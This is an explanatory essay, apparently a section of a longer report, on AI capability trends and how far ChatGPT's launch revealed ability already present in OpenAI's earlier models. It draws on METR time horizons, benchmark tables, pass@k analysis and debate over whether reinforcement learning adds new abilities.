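Ho and colleagues give GPT-3 a capability score of 1.01 and GPT-4 a score of 1.62, but they give no score for GPT-3.5. The GPT-3 score is for text-davinci-001, so it probably overstates the original model's capability. The best models improved by about 0.42 units a year over the long run, and at that rate the gap between the two scores would take about 17 months to close. text-davinci-001 came out at least 14 months before GPT-4, so GPT-4 was at most about three months ahead of that trend. If the starting date is GPT-3's release in 2020, GPT-4 was more than a year behind it. Ho and colleagues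 warn that estimates before 2023 are especially unreliable because they are based on only a handful of models, and they leave those years out of their main analysis.

METR, a California organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers gave people and AI models the same 170 tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

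A course page, *AI Doubling Rate*, reproduces METR's early time-horizon values of 2.4 seconds for GPT-2, 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36.3 seconds for GPT-3.5. METR first put GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes. In January 2026, after adding longer tasks and changing its testing software, METR (2026) lowered this to 3.5 minutes, with a range of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. It did not retest GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the January figure for GPT-4 is not final either.

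The early points are also less reliable because the original models were no longer available when METR ran its tests. For GPT-3, it used davinci-002, the replacement base model OpenAI offered in 2023, but plotted it at GPT-3's 2020 release date. For GPT-3.5, it seems to have used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was released in September 2023, and plotted it at March 2022. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 75.8% on GSM8K, against 47.3% for text-davinci-002, the model available to developers in March 2022. METR's chart may therefore overstate progress before ChatGPT and understate it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

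Taken at face value, GPT-3.5 was slightly behind the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and GPT-4 was about a year ahead of the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. A year is well within the uncertainty of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. GPT-4's horizon is also in a range where a small gain in ability can produce a large gain in the horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI.

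Both long-run measures show that progress sped up, but not until 2024. Ho and colleagues put the change in April 2024, when the annual gain of the best models almost doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But their method also detected accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none. In METR's data, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since the start of 2024. Ho and colleagues link the faster progress to reasoning models, which OpenAI and others trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

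## How much ability the earlier models already had

With careful prompts, developers could get roughly the same scores on many tests from OpenAI's earlier 2022 models as from ChatGPT's model. Mathematics is the main exception. Researchers use the term "capability overhang" for ability that a model has but its users are not yet using. The overhang behind ChatGPT dates from 2022, because the original GPT-3 was weak at reasoning even with well-written prompts.

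### The overhang argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers could use a model about as able as ChatGPT for months before the launch.
2. With a suitable prompt, that model performed about as well as ChatGPT.
3. The launch mainly changed how easy the model was to use.

Heaven (2023) interviewed four OpenAI staff members for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a cofounder, said that the raw capabilities of ChatGPT and the earlier models "don't actually differ substantially" on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Jan Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said OpenAI had tuned it from the same language model as InstructGPT by a similar method, and so had not wanted to oversell it. He added that the new conversational training data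 turned out to have "a big positive impact".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar account in StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (January 2023). He said the model had been in the API for about ten months before OpenAI made ChatGPT, and that he had expected someone else to build a chatbot with it.

These dates are a little too early. At the end of January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT launched, developers still had text-davinci-001, a tuned GPT-3. Its successor, text-davinci-002, scored about three times as high on GSM8K but did not come out until March. So it is plausible that a comparable model was available eight months before ChatGPT, but not ten.

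Schulman's statement is valuable because only OpenAI could test the November version of ChatGPT. But he gave no scores, and it is hard to reconcile his statement with the large mathematics gain in gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 unless most of that gain came from the January update.

### What better prompts could draw out

Zheng and colleagues ran several tests with different prompts, so their results can be used to check the second premise. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. ARC-c consists of difficult school science questions. In the table, "with reasoning" means the examples in the prompt included worked reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). All scores are percentages.

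| Test and prompt | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, no examples | 39.2 | 53.3 | 40.1 | 59.8 |
| HellaSwag, 1 example | 56.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 78.9 |
| HellaSwag, 10 examples | 73.4 | 66.4 | 65.3 | 79.8 |
| ARC-c, no examples | 78.0 | 72.4 | 75.8 | 81.4 |
| ARC-c, 25 examples | 85.3 | 79.8 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| BBH, 3 examples, answers only | 52.8 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 51.9 |
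| BBH, 3 examples with reasoning | 71.6 | 66.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 |
| GSM8K, 8 examples, answers only | 18.3 | 15.4 | 15.8 | 39.1 |
| GSM8K, 8 examples with reasoning | 60.2 | 47.3 | 59.4 | 78.2 |

On HellaSwag, the base model code-davinci-002 trailed ChatGPT's model by about 21 points with no examples in the prompt and by about 6 with ten. One example helped both models, so it did not narrow the gap. Going from one example to ten added 17 points for the base model but only one for ChatGPT's model. On ARC-c, the base model's small deficit disappeared with examples.

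Prompting code-davinci-002 to write out its reasoning made an even larger difference. Its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, rose from 18.3% to 60.2% without any change to the model. A developer who asked only for answers would have greatly underestimated its mathematical ability.

ChatGPT's users didn't need to put worked examples in their prompts. In September 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested the GPT-3.5 model then used in ChatGPT on GSM8K without giving it any examples, and it scored 61.3%. Code-davinci-002 had scored almost exactly the same with eight worked solutions in its prompt. The model tested was much later than the one ChatGPT launched with, but the comparison shows how tuning can replace work that users would otherwise have to do in the prompt.

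Scale AI's Yelp review test shows the same thing in models released before ChatGPT. text-davinci-002 needed four examples to classify the reviews about as well as text-davinci-003 did with none, and adding examples made the newer model slightly less accurate. Scale AI had a stake in the result because it had supplied the newer model's human feedback.

Code-davinci-002 did not match later models on every benchmark. With eight worked examples, it scored 18 points below gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 on GSM8K. On MGSM, the version translated into ten languages, it scored 7.9%, against 53.5% for gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. On DROP, a reading test that often involves arithmetic, it scored 10.7 with three examples, while text-davinci-003 scored 56.4.

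Formatting may explain some of these low scores. Meta's base models LLaMA-65B and Llama 2-70B also scored between 10 and 12 on DROP and about 4% on MGSM, although they solved more than half of the English GSM8K problems. DROP's score depends on how many words an answer shares with the correct one, so a base model that keeps writing after giving the answer loses marks. But a better prompt might not have fixed this, and Zheng and colleagues did not report trying one on these two tests.

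### GPT-3's smaller overhang

The original GPT-3, davinci, also had ability that a careless prompt would not reveal, as Ye and colleagues showed by removing the word "Answer" from their prompts. With the word included, davinci did well without examples in the prompt at judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Worked examples helped davinci most on tasks with an unusual output format, such as labelling parts of speech, and made little difference on tasks that depended on inference. This suggests that the examples mainly showed the model what the tester wanted and did little to improve its reasoning.

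Harder tests show much less hidden ability. Given eight examples with worked reasoning, davinci solved 12.1% of GSM8K problems, and it scored 0.0% on the competition problems in MATH with four examples. Cobbe and colleagues raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K to about 55%, but only with extra training and a second model. If latent ability includes anything that a little extra training can bring out, GPT-3 had a larger overhang, but an ordinary user could not have reached that ability by writing a better prompt.

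### Counting many attempts

Programming tests offer another way to look for latent ability, which is to let the model try each problem many times. To estimate pass@k by the method in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced HumanEval, the tester generates n programs for a problem and counts the number c that pass. *CodeGen* (2022) writes out the formula, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n:

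pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the probability that a random selection of k programs contains no correct one. Suppose a model writes 200 programs for a problem and 10 of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 190/200, or 5%. The chance that a random 100 of the programs include none of the 10 correct ones is less than one in a thousand, so pass@100 is about 99.9%. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore have a nearly perfect pass@100.

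Zheng and colleagues found a similar contrast on HumanEval:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 24.2 | 68.9 | 91.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 29.3 | 71.9 | 89.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.6 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 53.9 | 72.2 | 78.7 |

Pass@1 rose by 33 points from code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, while pass@100 fell by two points (three of the 164 problems). Zheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that tuning turned an existing ability to solve problems into an ability to solve them on the first try.

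The numbers support most of that interpretation. code-davinci-002 failed all 100 attempts on only 14 problems. Even if text-davinci-003 had solved those 14 every time, they would have added only 8.5 points to its pass@1 score, so at least three quarters of the gain must have come from problems that code-davinci-002 had solved at least once.

The size of the gain is less certain. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a pass@1 of 47.0% for code-davinci-002, almost twice the figure above, but nearly the same pass@100, 92.1%. The difference in pass@1 may come from the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Zheng and colleagues used 0.8 for programming, and they note that high temperatures lower pass@1 and tend to hurt base models most. At a temperature better suited to the base model, tuning might have added much less than 33 points.

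A high pass@100 score is good evidence that the ability was somewhere in the model, but much weaker evidence that people could have used it, because they would have had to tell which of the 100 answers was right. This is a serious limitation for most of what people ask a chatbot. Someone who wants advice on a contract gains nothing from one good answer among 99 bad ones if they can't tell which it is. A programmer with a set of tests can find the good answer automatically, but still has to write the tests and pay for the attempts.

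The measure also needs problems that are hard to solve by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model guessing at random would pick the right answer at least once in ten attempts about 94% of the time.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers have studied the same question in more detail in newer models, and they disagree about the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks whether the model's final answer is right or its code passes the tests, and training reinforces the successful attempts. RLHF instead rewards responses that a model of human preferences rates highly, so results about RLVR apply to OpenAI's 2022 models only by analogy.

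*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

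Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's correct answers. The researchers read its reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that RLVR made models more reliable at problems they could already solve, without giving them new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did expand the range of problems the learning model could solve.

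*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion. A typical training run gives the model eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which makes the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256 score, but it can make the model's answers less varied, which lowers the score on other problems. The average score can therefore fall even when training has produced real gains.

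The researchers found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in ordinary training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult tests.

The fall in pass@256 is poor evidence that training adds nothing, but it is harder to show that any particular ability is new. A model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so the model may have had a very small chance of solving some of the "unsolvable" problems.

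The two sides also disagree about what should count as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about a third of the time. Researchers could call that improvement a new ability or better reliability and still expect the same test scores.

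More recent work has not settled whether training adds abilities that the base model lacked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports lasting gains beyond the base model on some difficult programming tasks and plateaus on others. It suggests that findings often conflict because some base models already suit the task better than others. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which answers a model gave, but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic.

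The HumanEval results for OpenAI's models look more like the pattern Yue and colleagues describe. The main evidence is that code-davinci-002 could already solve more than 90% of the problems, so there were few new ones for RLHF to add. The small fall in pass@100 is weaker evidence, because Chen and colleagues have shown how such a fall can mislead.

### Following a plain request

Another objection to the overhang argument is that following a plain request is itself a capability, because a model that needs ten examples to do a task is worse for most purposes than one that needs none.

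In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of March 2022, human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time on requests from OpenAI's customers. Giving GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions narrowed the gap, but raters still preferred the tuned model 71% of the time.

Raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have known more, so the raters must have been rewarding something other than knowledge. Both models came from the GPT-3 family, so code-davinci-002 did not contribute to the result.

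It is less clear whether tuning added this capability or only brought it out. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *What's actually going on in the mind of the model* argued that GPT-3 could already follow instructions if the prompt set them out as questions and answers. The InstructGPT results suggest this is partly right, since a prompt recovered some but not all of tuning's advantage.

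In a post published eleven days after ChatGPT's launch, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace each of its abilities to a stage of training. According to *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, they thought that GPT-3's original training supplied its knowledge and its ability to learn from examples, while complex reasoning probably came from training on code. They hypothesized that training on code adds abilities and instruction tuning unlocks them. They also thought that tuning had traded some of ChatGPT's ability to learn from examples for the ability to keep track of a conversation.

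Later test results fit the claim about tuning fairly well. FeedME tuning made code-davinci-002 slightly worse on most of Zheng and colleagues' tests, though it had improved the weaker davinci. Ten examples raised code-davinci-002's HellaSwag score by 34 points, but text-davinci-002's by only 13. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found more generally that the scores of instruction-tuned models correlate with those of their base models when the base models are given examples. Despite this correlation, tuning could still add ability on particular tasks.

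Even if following plain requests counts as a capability, much of it predates ChatGPT. With no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 scored 53.3% on HellaSwag, closer to gpt-3.5-turbo-0301's 59.8% than to code-davinci-002's 39.2%.

### Chat training and the free website

ChatGPT combined a model tuned for conversation with a free website, and benchmarks can measure only the effect of the tuning. On ARC-c, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 beat text-davinci-003 by 5.6 points with no examples in the prompt and by 0.1 points with 25. This result would be expected if chat training mainly made existing ability easier to use. On HellaSwag, it led by 20 points with no examples and by 14.5 with ten, so adding examples to the older model's prompt does not account for the whole gain.

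These tests also don't measure how well a model improves its answers through conversation, which was part of what chat training was for. The model answers each question once, but Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT's users could get what they wanted "by going back and forth". A model that responds well to corrections could be much more useful without scoring any higher on MMLU.

The website changed who could use the model and how much it cost them, but not its answers on benchmarks. Altman said in January 2023 that OpenAI had kept encouraging people to build a chatbot on its models and that they "wouldn't quite do it". A commenter on *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* replied that OpenAI had long banned most interesting uses of chatbots. If so, OpenAI's rules may have helped keep the models' ability out of public view.

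*Scale, schlep, and systems* puts ChatGPT's user count at 100 million by February 2023. OpenAI introduced the chat training and the free website together, so that figure can't show how much each contributed to the response. To separate them, OpenAI would have had to put an older model, such as text-davinci-002, on a similar free website. In a later interview transcribed by CEO Interviews, Altman said he couldn't explain why GPT-3.5, rather than the model before or after it, had won over the public.
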